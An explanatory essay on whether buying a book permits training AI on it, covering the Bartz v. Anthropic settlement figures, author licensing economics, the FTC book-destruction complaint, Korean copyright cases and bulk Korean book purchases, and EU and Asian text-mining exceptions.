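Anthropic is also the defendant in a pending case in California. In March 2026 music publishers including Universal and Concord asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that the company had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they object both to the training and to lyrics in Claude's answers. Alsup did not face the question about answers, because the *Bartz* authors had made no claim about them. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces.

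Lee's comments have given each side some hope. On 21 October 2026 she suggested that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She has not yet ruled.

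In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, describes them as the most important opportunity so far to resolve the question. Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, whose precedents help both sides. The Google Books ruling helps OpenAI because Google copied millions of entire books and still won. In *Texaco*, however, the appeals court counted lost licence fees as market harm, which helps the copyright owners. The Copyright Alliance's brief argues that a robust market for training licences already exists, which makes lost fees easier to prove than they were when Bibas ruled.

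*The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists other cases against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia in which the firm expected major motions during 2026. If Stein rules against OpenAI, he will be the first US judge to reject a fair use defence for training a large language model. The Second Circuit will then probably have to decide whether he or the California judges were right.

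## What do authors and publishers lose if one purchase is enough?

If one purchase is enough, the $8 novel's author gets nothing from an AI company that buys it used and about $2 from one that buys it new. A training licence on the terms HarperCollins offered its authors in 2024 would pay her $2,500. AI companies reply that she has not lost the $2,500, because if one purchase is enough, she never had a right to charge it.

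### Four ways to get one novel

The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract* gives the usual hardcover royalty as 10 per cent of the list price for the first 5,000 copies. Publishers tend to receive about half the list price after discounts to booksellers, so a $20 hardcover earns the author $2 and leaves the publisher about $8 for costs and profit. A $20 trade paperback would earn the author $1.50, at the standard rate of 7.5 per cent.

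HarperCollins asked thousands of authors for permission to include their nonfiction books in an AI licence. It offered $5,000 per title, to be split equally between author and publisher, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* reports that the buyer is Microsoft and the licence lasts three years.

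Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of the settlement payment for each pirated book. She subtracted about $122.5 million in legal fees and other costs from the $1.5 billion settlement, then divided the rest by the 440,490 works claimed by their owners. The result was $3,127 per work, or about $1,564 each if author and publisher split it equally.

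| How the company gets the novel | Company pays | Author gets | Publisher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a used copy | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Buys a new hardcover | $20 | $2 | About $8, before its costs |
| Buys a three-year training licence | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Pirates it, then pays through the settlement | About $3,109 | About $1,564 | About $1,564 |

The $3,109 is $1.5 billion divided by all 482,460 listed works. The owners' shares add up to slightly more because some works were unclaimed, which leaves more for the others.

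These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The $8 and $20 prices are examples.
- The author has sold fewer than 5,000 hardcovers and has already earned back her advance, the money the publisher paid her up front. Until she does, new royalties count against the advance and she receives nothing extra.
- HarperCollins's terms for nonfiction would also apply to a novel.
- The novel is on the settlement list, the publishing contract is still in force, and both owners made valid claims. If the rights have returned to the author, she gets the whole $3,127.
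- Nobody pays tax or an agent's commission, and the settlement fund earns no interest.

The author's share of the HarperCollins licence equals the royalties on 1,250 hardcovers. The licence expires, and it limits AI output to 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book's text. But a company that relies on a purchase can use its scan indefinitely, for as many models as it likes. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it doesn't limit future use.

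The gap also widens with each company that wants the book. The author earns $20 if ten companies each buy a new hardcover, and $25,000 if all ten buy licences on HarperCollins's terms, although there is no evidence that ten companies would license an ordinary novel at that price.

Anthropic paid nearly 400 times the price of a used copy for each pirated book on the list. That gives other companies a strong reason to stop pirating books, but under Alsup's rulings the cheapest lawful alternative is to buy them second-hand. An author may receive over a thousand dollars for a book Anthropic pirated, but at most a royalty for one it only bought and scanned.

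Authors and publishers also disagree about how to divide the money. The Authors Guild argues that an equal split of a training licence gives publishers "far too much", because standard contracts leave those rights with the author. The Guild would give publishers little more than their costs and the equivalent of an agent's fee. Some authors also think an equal split of the settlement gives publishers too much. According to Writer Beware, Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list, so its half would be about $21 million at the original estimate of $3,000 per title.

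### Did the court count the purchases as revenue?

Some coverage suggests that Alsup approved the scanning partly because it put money into publishing. Bizhankook's *U.S. Court Rules 'Physical Book Scanning' for AI Training is 'Legal'*, a machine translation of a Korean article, reports that the court credited Anthropic with providing "direct revenue to the publishing market" and concluded that this reduced the harm to the books' value.

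Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the market effect of the format change as neutral and pointed out that a company can buy used copies without paying authors. On training, he decided the market factor for Anthropic because he thought the training copies would not displace demand for the authors' books in any way that copyright law recognises. He did not rely on the revenue from Anthropic's purchases for either conclusion.

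Judge Alsup assumed that the scanning had cost authors some digital sales, but gave the loss no weight. The Authors Guild argues that he should have counted it, because authors license print, electronic and audio rights separately and the Copyright Act was meant to let them do so.

The Guild describes the industry correctly, but at ordinary consumer prices the loss is small. The standard e-book royalty is 25 per cent of the publisher's receipts, so if an e-book costs $12 and the publisher receives half, the author loses $1.50. The author loses much more only if the publisher could have charged an AI company a special fee for training, and Alsup held that copyright does not guarantee one.

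### Can an author lose a fee that nobody owes her?

Bartz, Graeber and Johnson argued that Anthropic's training had damaged an emerging market for training licences. Anthropic replied that negotiating licences would cost it more than they were worth, so it would either stop dealing with copyright owners or stop developing the technology. Alsup thought the evidence could support either account. He assumed in the authors' favour that such a market could develop, but held that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

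Chhabria made the usual objection to counting lost licence fees, which is that the argument is circular because the author has to assume she is owed the fee. By the same reasoning, a critic who quotes a paragraph from her novel would harm her market by not paying her $50 for the quotation. Almost every fair use would then count as harmful, since a copyright owner can always name a price.

Authors can make the same complaint about Alsup's answer. They have a right to a training fee unless training is fair use. A judge is supposed to consider market harm when deciding whether it is, so a judge who ignores the lost fee because training is fair has also assumed the conclusion.

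Alsup could answer that he had already found training transformative and the amount copied reasonable before he considered the effect on the market. That makes his reasoning less circular, but it also means that once the other factors favour the company, lost licence fees can never change the result, however many licences publishers sell.

Some courts try to avoid the problem by asking whether a licensing market already exists, which they can at least check with evidence. The Second Circuit counted lost licence fees against Texaco, and Alsup distinguished that case partly because the publishers there were already selling licences for the same kind of copying. The Authors Guild says that a market for training licences has also developed and asks why Alsup ignored it.

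But the people who want courts to recognise a licensing market can help create the evidence for it. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) quotes one stated aim, "to make sure AI use becomes part of a licensing regime" instead of fair use. This isn't improper, since a publisher that believes it owns a right should try to sell it. Still, an AI company may pay for a licence to avoid a lawsuit, or to get clean files and accurate catalogue data, so its payment doesn't prove that it needed permission.

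The circularity objection therefore weakens both sides' arguments. A judge should probably decide the case on other evidence, such as the purpose of the training and its effect on book sales. The licensing market is more useful for testing Anthropic's claim that buying permission would be unworkable.

### How much companies are paying

Publishers already license a good deal of material for AI. Wiley, an American academic publisher, earned $16 million from AI licensing in its research division in the quarter ending July 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). That was nearly 6 per cent of the division's sales. Wiley also announced a $20 million licensing project with a large technology company, which included other publishers' content.

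In March 2026 the UK Publishers Association published a report on the AI licensing market. CEPIC's *Content Superpower* (2026), a picture-industry association's summary of the report, says that British publishers had licensed content for text and data mining for a decade and were selling AI training licences by 2023. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* adds that the number of publishers active in AI licensing should almost double in 2026. The Publishers Association represents sellers and has a reason to present the market as healthy, but its account fits Wiley's results.

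This makes it hard to argue that no licensing market can work, though it is weaker evidence for a market in novels. Wiley's revenue came from research publishing, where a company may want thousands of journal articles that it could not easily buy second-hand. The British report also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while answering a question. A company that wants current articles for this purpose needs continuing access, which an old printed copy cannot provide.

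The trade in licences seems to have continued after Alsup's ruling, since the British association was forecasting rapid growth nine months later. But a company offered a $5,000 licence for a novel has an obvious reason to buy the $8 copy instead if both permit the same training. Licences for books like hers may survive mainly where publishers offer something extra, such as better files or protection from lawsuits elsewhere.

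### Would people stop writing books?

Kim Si-yeol, who directs copyright policy at the Korean Publishers Association, told Bizhankook that books could become "a cheap reservoir for AI" available for the price of one copy. He doubted that people would then want to publish their work as books, and warned that AI could stagnate too if the supply of good writing dried up.

One purchase per company is a poor way to finance a book. Textbook publishers survive because each student or library needs a copy, but an AI company can serve millions of customers after buying one. Anthropic's own lawyer recognised how much publishers depend on repeated sales, accepting at the hearing before Alsup that letting anyone with a research purpose take textbooks for free "would destroy the academic publishing market".

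But Kim's conclusion does not follow from the low price alone. Authors wrote books before anyone offered them training fees, and training on a used copy does not reduce what they already earn from readers. Their incentive to write falls if AI output takes those readers away (the market dilution problem) or if they lose licence income they had come to rely on.

That income could matter to some authors. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, had questioned whether training licences would pay enough to interest authors. But she told Publishers Weekly that an author with ten HarperCollins titles, earning $2,500 on each, would receive "meaningful money". An author with one eligible book and one offer every three years would average about $833 a year, which would be welcome but is unlikely to affect whether she writes another book.

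#### Paying for what readers learn

AI companies answer that copyright has never given authors a share of what people earn by using what they learn from books. A medical student may buy a textbook once and use it throughout her career, and the author cannot claim part of her salary.

This is a good reason not to measure the author's loss by the value of Claude. But the student does not copy the book, so the argument leaves open whether the author can charge for copying. It also depends on the ordinary price of a book being fair for every kind of use. Publishers set that price for people who read one copy, and they had no reason to consider what a company might pay to train on it.

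#### Finding millions of owners

The cost of licensing is a stronger objection. A company that wants a million books must find out who owns the training rights to each one, agree on terms, and pay. Many owners will be hard to trace, and even HarperCollins had to ask each author.

The *Bartz* settlement is an unusual test of how hard it is to find copyright owners. According to the final approval order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations and commercial databases. It sent notices to 594,945 possible owners and reached at least one for 99.5 per cent of the listed works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works. The administrator estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or roughly $31 per work.

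The $31 is much less than Anthropic's argument might suggest, but a licensing programme would probably cost more. The settlement list contained only books with registered copyrights, which are easier to trace, and the prospect of about $3,000 per work gave owners a reason to reply. A class settlement also binds owners who stay silent, whereas a licence needs their consent. Even so, $31 is small compared with a $5,000 fee, so for registered books the fee looks like a greater obstacle than finding the owner.

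#### Who can afford the fees

According to Alsup's findings, Anthropic needed at least hundreds of thousands of books for each model. At HarperCollins's price, licences for 300,000 books would cost $1.5 billion, the same as Anthropic's settlement. Used copies at $8 each would cost $2.4 million, plus scanning. A large company might be able to afford either, but a start-up could afford only the used copies.

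If every developer must pay $5,000 per book, the rule could protect the richest companies from new competitors. But $5,000 is only one publisher's price. Owners could charge small companies less or ask for a share of revenue, and lawmakers could require similar terms through a compulsory payment scheme. Authors may also reasonably ask why they should give up their fees to subsidise competition between AI companies.

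Exclusive licences are a more serious danger to newcomers, because a publisher could license its books to one AI company and refuse the others. If one purchase is enough, a newcomer can get around such a deal by buying the same books second-hand, as long as it can still find copies.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 21 August 2026, American civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, to investigate AI companies that buy books in bulk and destroy them. In their letter, published as Demand Progress Education Fund's *AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026), the groups did not ask the FTC to restrict training. Axios first reported the request in *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026).

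The groups rely on a theory called input foreclosure, in which a dominant company keeps competitors from getting something they need. Books written before generative AI are valuable for training because they contain no AI-generated text, and nobody can produce more of them. If a company buys the last copies of some titles, scans them and destroys the paper, its competitors can no longer get those texts. The groups argue that this could be an unfair method of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act. They also suggest that the FTC use section 6(b), which lets it require companies to supply information for a study.

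Alsup's ruling would not prevent such an investigation. He decided whether Anthropic had infringed copyright, and fair use is not a defence to a competition claim. His reasoning may make the problem slightly worse, because it gives a company that has destroyed a scarce book a copyright reason to keep the surviving file from competitors.

The letter's argument about scarcity is weak, because the groups acknowledge that the public record does not show how often the destroyed books were among the last surviving copies. They want the FTC to find out. Nicastro (2026), in *AI Companies Are Destroying Books*, replies that publishers can print more copies, that out-of-print books are often still plentiful, and that companies have plenty of other training data. He sees no evidence that AI companies have used their buying power to drive up book prices, and thinks bulk orders help booksellers clear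 stock they might otherwise never sell.

Nicastro is probably right about most of the books. If Anthropic destroys one copy of a novel that sold 50,000, a competitor can easily buy another. His point about reprinting is weaker for an obscure title whose publisher has closed or would lose money on a new printing. But the effect on AI development would be significant only if competitors lost access to many such books, and the groups have not shown that this has happened.

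They do have evidence that Anthropic is not the only company buying books to scan. *앤트로픽, 책 수백만권 사재기해 절단까지…美시민단체 “FTC 조사해야* (문, 2026) summarises 404 Media's report that a bookshop put tracking devices in an order of 1,000 books, which went to a scanning facility in an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. This supports the claim that large companies are buying books through ordinary dealers, but not that they are exhausting the supply.

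The FTC had not announced an investigation by early December 2026. Axios described the agency under the Trump administration as friendly to American business but concerned about the dominance of large technology companies, so its response is hard to predict. Authors would receive no money even if a complaint succeeded. The FTC might stop a company from destroying scarce books, but the company could still buy a used copy, scan it and keep the paper in storage.

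## How would South Korean law answer the question?

In February 2026, soon after the Project Panama documents became public, South Korea's Weekly Kyunghyang asked whether buying a book should permit training on it. Korean law lets the buyer of the $8 novel resell it or cut it up. A company that scans the book and trains on the file needs either the author's permission or a fair use defence, as in the United States. The Korean fair use provision closely resembles the American one, but Korean courts have little experience applying it to AI, and they rejected the defence in the closest case so far.

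### The five acts in Korea

Article 20 of Korea's Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to distribute copies of their work. That right ends for a particular copy once someone has sold it with the copyright owner's permission. This rule, called exhaustion, is like the American first-sale doctrine in that it limits only the right to distribute that copy. Article 16 gives authors a separate right to reproduce the work, which they keep after a copy is sold.

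| What the company does | Korean rule | Does it need permission or an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the used novel | The distribution right in this copy ended with its first authorised sale (article 20) | No |
| Cuts it up | Destroying one's own copy is neither reproduction nor distribution | No |
| Scans the pages | Reproduction (article 16) | Yes |
| Keeps the file | Keeping a file makes no new copy, but the reason for keeping it may affect fair use | Not separately |
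| Copies the file to train a model | Reproduction (article 16) | Yes |

Article 30, on private copying, would not excuse the company's scan. It allows people to copy a published work for personal use, or for use at home or in a similarly small circle, as long as they are not seeking a profit. A reader may therefore scan her own novel at home and read it on a tablet. A company building a commercial product is seeking a profit, and a collection open to hundreds of engineers is shared far more widely than it would be in a household. Buying the book does not change this, because article 30 depends on how someone uses the copy, not on what they paid for the book.

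An author could argue that article 30 should also limit fair use. The legislature considered copying for convenience and allowed it only without a profit motive, so a court should not let companies do it for profit under another article. But the company would have a good answer. Korea added fair use to the Act in December 2011 for situations that the listed exceptions did not cover, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *「생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 “공정이용” 안내서」 발간* (2026). A business scanning its own books is arguably one of those situations.

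### Fair use without a settled test

Korea has no text and data mining exception, a statutory rule permitting copying for computational analysis. A company that trains on books without a licence must therefore rely on article 35-5, the fair use provision. In a newsletter on the American cases, Shin & Kim (2025) found this article so similar to section 107 of the US Copyright Act that they expected the US rulings to become important reference material in Korea.

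Article 35-5 lists the same four factors as the American fair use statute, but only the American statute requires courts to consider whether a use is commercial. A company might therefore argue that its profits should count for less under Korean law than under American law, but a Korean court has already counted a profit motive against a defendant in a case about language data.

Unlike section 107, Article 35-5 also has a general condition that the use must not conflict with the normal way of exploiting the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Shin & Kim point out that courts and companies had no clear criteria for judging whether a use meets this condition. The company with the $8 novel would say that publishers normally exploit a novel by selling it to readers, and that a private scan does not interfere with those sales. The author would reply that publishers now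 sell training licences too. Korean judges would then face the dispute about lost licence fees that divided American judges.

Some Korean writers think training should pass the test easily. An article from the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) argues that machine learning is a "non-expressive" use, because a computer does not enjoy a work or try to understand what its author meant. On this view, copyright law is written with human users in mind, and copying that conveys none of the expression to anyone should not infringe.

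This is a reasonable argument about the purpose of the copying, and it resembles Alsup's. But it applies better to a program that counts words than to a company that chose books because they were well written. The copies also contain all of the author's expression, even if no person reads them, so the argument is better support for a fair use defence than for the claim that the company needs no defence.

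*Archival Institutions and Copyright in Korea* (2023) was more cautious about text and data mining, because Korean courts had not yet used the fair use doctrine and because people commonly used the collected data to train models that generate similar material. The second reason applies directly to novels and is close to the market dilution argument.

Kim Kyung-hwan, managing partner of the Minhoo law firm, told Bizhankook in early 2026 that Korea had no precedent on transformative use and that lawyers would have to see whether its courts adopted the American standards. He added that authors needed appropriate compensation because a policy that considered only industrial development could stifle their rights. That October, 백's *종이책 스캔해 AI 모델 학습* (2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported that it was still uncertain whether existing law could stop a company from scanning lawfully bought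 books for training.

Korean judges who consult *Bartz* could accept Alsup's ruling on scanning without his ruling on training, or the reverse. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Trained on Millions of Books Avoids Liability* says Alsup approved the use of "lawfully purchased books" in training, but his approval did not depend on the purchase.

### The e-books that became a corpus

The closest Korean decision concerns a corpus, a large collection of text arranged for computer analysis. The National Institute of Korean Language, a public body, builds one called Everybody's Corpus for language research and dictionary-making, and developers have more recently used it to train language models. Bizhankook's *National Institute of Korean Language 'Corpus' Project Copyright Lawsuit* reports how the publisher Woongjin lost a lawsuit over the corpus.

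Woongjin had a contract worth 3.06 billion won (about $2.2 million) to collect written material for the institute. Its subsidiary Woongjin Bookcen supplied texts from Booktopia, an e-book company acquired in 2010. In 2022 publishers complained that the project had used about 16,000 e-books without permission. Seventy-eight copyright owners of books published by Communication Books later sued for damages and won. Woongjin appealed, and the Seoul Central District Court upheld the decision.

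Woongjin argued that it had inherited the necessary rights along with Booktopia's business, but the court did not accept this. Authors' contracts typically allow a publisher to publish a book or offer it as an e-book, and the judges doubted that such contracts also allowed the publisher to copy the text, process it and supply it as a different product.

The court also rejected fair use. It accepted that the corpus served the public interest, but Woongjin had done the work for profit. Its contract required it to check who owned the rights, obtain permission and spend at least 80 per cent of the fee on doing so. The judges added that a licensing market had already formed as demand for AI databases grew, and that the public interest in developing AI did not override the owners' legitimate interests.

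That last point is the most worrying for AI companies. Unlike Alsup, the Seoul court treated a market for licences as a reason to protect authors. A Korean judge who followed the Seoul court would probably give significant weight to the $2,500 that the author of the $8 novel might have earned from a licence.

But the case does not settle whether a company may scan a book it bought and train on it. Woongjin delivered the texts to a customer, whereas Anthropic kept its scans inside the company. Woongjin also ignored a contract that had set money aside for permissions, which made it hard to argue that asking for permission was impractical. And the court considered how a dataset was made, not how a model was trained. Woongjin decided not to appeal, so the Supreme Court has not reviewed the reasoning.

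#### What the authors won

The 78 plaintiffs received about 3.44 million won in total, an average of 44,000 won or roughly $30 each. The court took 70 per cent of an e-book's list price, multiplied it by five copies, and adjusted the result for each plaintiff's share of the rights. Under that formula, the sole owner of a $12 e-book would get $42.

Asking permission first would have cost more. Eighty per cent of Woongjin's fee was about 2.45 billion won, or about 153,000 won ($110) for each of the 16,000 e-books. Woongjin Bookcen did face other costs, since a separate 2023 agreement with the Korean Publishers Association and the institute included additional usage fees and a shorter period of use. Still, damages at this level would not deter a large AI company. An injunction, a court order to stop using the books, would be a greater threat, but the plaintiffs here won damages.

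### What the Naver case could settle

Korean lawyers have been waiting for a ruling in a lawsuit by the three national broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, against Naver, which runs the country's main web portal and develops its own language models. The broadcasters say they supplied news for people to read on the portal, not for training AI. In early 2026, Bizhankook described the case as an important milestone because it could give Korea its first decision on fair use in training generative AI.

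Naver has two other arguments, and either could keep the court from reaching that question. It says that even if it did train on the news, its terms of service allow it to use content for "research and development of new services". It also says that copyright does not protect reports of facts.

Naver's argument about its terms of service resembles the one Woongjin lost, since both companies relied on contracts made for a different purpose. Naver's position is stronger because its terms at least mention developing new services. The broadcasters can answer that a clause about improving a news portal should not cover a language model that might make visiting the portal unnecessary. Naver is right that nobody owns facts, such as a minister's resignation, but a long report can still contain original expression.

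Neither argument would help the buyer of the $8 novel. The author has not agreed to any terms of service with the company, and a novel is not a report of facts. If Naver wins on its contract, it will remain unclear whether fair use in Korea covers training on books. A ruling on article 35-5 would be much more useful to both sides, even though Naver received the articles from the broadcasters and did not scan them.

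### Korean books by the box

Until autumn 2026, Koreans discussed book scanning mainly as an American matter. Then reports appeared that Anthropic had also been buying Korean books through Woongjin Bookcen, the company that had supplied e-books to the corpus. Woongjin Bookcen told the news agency Newsis that it signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and delivered the books in 2025, but would not say how many (*美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?*, 2026).

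Newsis found shipping records showing that Woongjin Bookcen sent 3,113 boxes of books to Better World Books, a company that supplies Anthropic. They went in four consignments: 864 and 744 boxes in March 2025, 641 in July 2025 and 864 in June 2026. Better World Books has other customers, so the records do not prove that Anthropic received every box.

Anthropic received 80 tonnes of Korean-language books, according to the headline of *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）* in 中央日報, the Japanese edition of the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper. At half a kilogram per book, that would be about 160,000 books. The media scholar Lee Kwang-suk gives a higher figure of several hundred thousand in *‘파나마 프로젝트’가 무너뜨린 건 저작권만이 아니다* (2026), a column in the Hankyoreh's weekly magazine, 한겨레21. All of these are estimates or partial records, but together they make a substantial purchase very likely.

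Woongjin Bookcen said it had treated the contract as an ordinary export sale because few people were thinking about AI training in 2024. It has since turned down another inquiry and says it will avoid any deal that might supply an AI company.

Other buyers have approached the large bookshops. Kyobo Book Centre said that ten overseas companies, some American or British, had contacted it since early 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree*). Each wanted one copy apiece of roughly 100,000 titles. Many called themselves wholesalers. Some denied that the books were for training AI but named data companies as the final recipients. Kyobo refused because it could not rule out AI training. Another bookseller, Yes24, met an American distributor that wanted used books in bulk, but the distributor stopped replying.

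An order for one copy of each title makes more sense for a library, or for a company that needs each text only once, than for a wholesaler, who would want more copies of the popular books. A buyer quoted in the headline of 백 (2026), *“서점 차리나?” 수상한 대량구매*, said the books were for libraries overseas. The same article reports the first confirmed case of a Korean AI company buying used books itself.

Buying books would cost far less than licensing them, which explains the interest. If new copies cost $20 each, 100,000 titles would cost $2 million, while licences for them on HarperCollins's terms would cost $500 million.

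#### Which country's law applies?

Copyright law is territorial, so whether copying infringes generally depends on the law of the country where it happens. If Woongjin Bookcen sells a Korean novel to an American company that scans it in Nevada, the sale raises no problem under article 20, and the scan is a matter for American courts. A Korean author could sue there, but would have to deal with Alsup's reasoning rather than article 35-5.

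Korean courts would apply Korean law if a company scanned the books or trained on them in Korea. The Korean company that bought used books is therefore a better test case than Anthropic. For the same reason, a strict new Korean law on training might bind domestic companies while foreign ones shipped the same books abroad and copied them there.

A bookshop can refuse an order, as Kyobo did, whether or not the law permits scanning. Refusing works for new books sold through a few large chains, but much less well for used books, because a buyer needs only one copy and can get it from any of many dealers.

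### What publishers and AI companies want

The Korean Publishers Association wants to negotiate with AI companies over training rather than ban it. In September 2025 it asked its members to let it bargain on their behalf, because it feared that publishers bargaining alone would accept bad terms. A significant number had agreed by early 2026, according to Bizhankook. In May 2026, Kim Taeheon spoke for the association about a market that would offer good data at reasonable prices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *At First Press Conference, Kim Taeheon Addresses Copyright for AI Learning Data*. The association also wants early government support and a requirement that companies label their training data.

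Collective negotiation would partly answer the companies' complaint that they cannot deal with thousands of owners. But the Woongjin ruling creates a problem for the publishers. If a typical contract gives a publisher only the right to publish a book and sell it as an e-book, the publisher cannot license training without the author's permission. The association may therefore be offering to negotiate over rights that many of its members do not hold.

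Bizhankook reports that Korean AI companies have mostly obtained book data by contract, but that they and the publishers disagree widely about what the data is worth. Publishers fear that the American ruling will push the price down. At least one large company, Naver, also argues in its defence that it can train without a separate licence on content it already has for another service.

The bulk orders made publishers more insistent. In October 2026 the association began asking bookshops, distributors, used-book dealers and publishers about suspicious purchases, and one of its officials proposed a joint body to work for compensation and legislation. A separate group, the Korean Publishers Society, appealed for fair payment. According to Lee, more than 240 publishers and organisations signed the appeal, along with 702 authors, translators, illustrators and publishing professionals.

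Park Jung-in, a copyright specialist at Duksung Women's University, told Lee that copyright owners have legal rights but struggle to enforce them. An owner who cannot find out whether a company has scanned her book can't prove infringement or negotiate a price. Park wants a procedure that would let owners check where training data came from and how companies used it. This seems the most practical of the publishers' demands, because it would be useful however the courts rule on fair use.

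Lee Kwang-suk, the columnist in 한겨레21, complains that courts have considered only whether AI companies acquired their data lawfully and have ignored what the companies take from common human knowledge. He also thinks licensing deals mostly benefit large publishers and media companies, while individual writers have no say. He would like writers' unions and cooperatives to bargain directly, and AI companies to pay into a public fund that supports new writing.

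Lee is not quite fair to the courts, because Alsup and Chhabria both considered at length what training does with a book, and neither made his decision on training depend on a lawful purchase. Lee also describes fair use as limited to personal, educational and non-commercial purposes, which is wrong in both countries. His criticism of licensing is more convincing. Authors whose books are easiest to replace have the least power to negotiate, and a deal between an association and an AI company could leave them with very little.

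### Guidance from the government

On 26 February 2026 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published a guide to fair use in training generative AI. According to Shin & Kim, it sets out basic standards and points to consider when deciding whether training meets article 35-5. The guide is part of a wider plan with the science ministry and the national AI strategy committee to help the AI and cultural industries grow together.

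The guide may help a company to plan, but it cannot make training lawful, because judges interpret article 35-5 for themselves. A company that followed the guide could still lose in court. The government had recognised this before the guide came out. According to Stephens, in *Korea's AI Action Plan*, the government wrote in point 32 of the plan that guidelines would let companies use copyrighted data "with greater confidence" but were unlikely to remove all the legal uncertainty on their own.

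Stephens, a copyright writer who criticises the plan, replies that voluntary licences would remove the uncertainty and the risk of lawsuits. He sees even less reason for a new exception because South Korea already has fair use. He is right that a licensed company runs little risk of being sued by the licensor. But voluntary licences do not help with books whose copyright owners cannot be found, and fair use offers little certainty because no Korean court has ruled on how it applies to training.

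A rule that let companies use books first and pay later would solve the problem of missing owners. It would also take away authors' chance to refuse, which is usually their best means of getting a good price. The outcome for authors would depend largely on who set the payment and how they learned that a company owed them one. If a court calculated it as in the Woongjin case, the author of a $12 e-book would receive $42. If companies did not have to disclose which books they had used, many authors would never know to claim the payment.

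Lawmakers have also tried to create an exception for data analysis. One bill lapsed when the previous National Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the current Assembly introduced another, which was still in committee after Alsup's ruling. Until the Assembly passes such a law or a court applies article 35-5 to a scanned book, a Korean company that buys the $8 novel will own the copy but can't be sure it may train AI on it.

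## What would rules written for AI training change?

The European Union, Japan and Singapore have statutes that can allow AI training without payment to the author, although EU law lets the author opt out. None of these statutes requires a company to buy the book, but in the EU and Singapore, buying it is one way to meet the requirement that the company have lawful access to it. Several newer proposals would require either a royalty or the author's consent, even if the company had bought the book.

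| Rule | Status | Does buying the novel matter? | What else does the company need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 4 | In force | Sufficient for access, but not required | No opt-out by the author, and deletion of the file once mining no longer needs it |
| Japan, article 30-4 | In force | Not required | A purpose other than enjoying the work, and no unreasonable harm to the author |
| Singapore, section 244 | In force | Sufficient for access, but not required | No use of the file for anything except analysis |
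| UK, section 29A | In force, under review | Not sufficient | A non-commercial research purpose |
| India's compulsory licence | Working paper | Sufficient for access only | Royalties |
| US, Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Irrelevant | The author's prior consent |
| US, TRAIN Act | Not passed | Irrelevant | Disclosure when a copyright owner demands it |

### The European exception

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let anyone, including businesses, copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as automated analysis of "text and data in digital form" that produces information such as patterns and correlations. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* lists three conditions: the copier must have lawful access, the copyright owner must not have reserved their rights, and the copies must be made solely for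 mining.

A company has lawful access to the $8 novel if it buys the book or borrows it from a library, but not if it downloads it from LibGen. Article 4 therefore makes the source of the book a condition of lawful training, a condition Judge Alsup did not impose.

The words "in digital form" leave some doubt about whether the exception covers scanning. An author could argue that it excludes a paper novel because there is no digital text to mine until the company has copied the book. The company could answer that article 4 covers copies made for the purposes of mining, and that it scanned the book for that purpose. The company seems to have the better argument, but the EU's top court has not ruled on it.

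A separate exception in article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries. Unlike article 4, it does not let copyright owners opt out or override it by contract. If the company signed a promise not to mine the novel when buying it from a European publisher, article 4 would not release the company from that promise.

#### Does a notice in the book count?

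Article 4(3) removes the exception when the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". Under the directive's preamble, only machine-readable reservations count for material on the public internet. For other material, the preamble also mentions contracts and "a unilateral declaration". A sentence on a printed book's copyright page that refuses AI training is a unilateral declaration, so it probably counts. In the United States, the same sentence adds almost nothing to an author's rights.

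The rule for websites has proved harder to satisfy. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset used to train image generators. His picture agency's website banned automated use in ordinary English. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION and did not accept the ban as machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. A novelist with a printed notice may therefore be better protected than a photographer with an online one, if the company worked from the paper book.

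The $8 novel is second-hand, however, and may be older than the directive, in which case it will have no notice. The author cannot add one to a copy already sold, but she could put a declaration on her website or in the next edition. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of *works*, not of particular copies, which suggests that a later declaration could cover old copies too. But a reservation must also be made "in an appropriate manner", and a company could reasonably argue that a notice it had no way of finding does not qualify. A public register of reservations, searchable by title or ISBN, would solve most of these problems.

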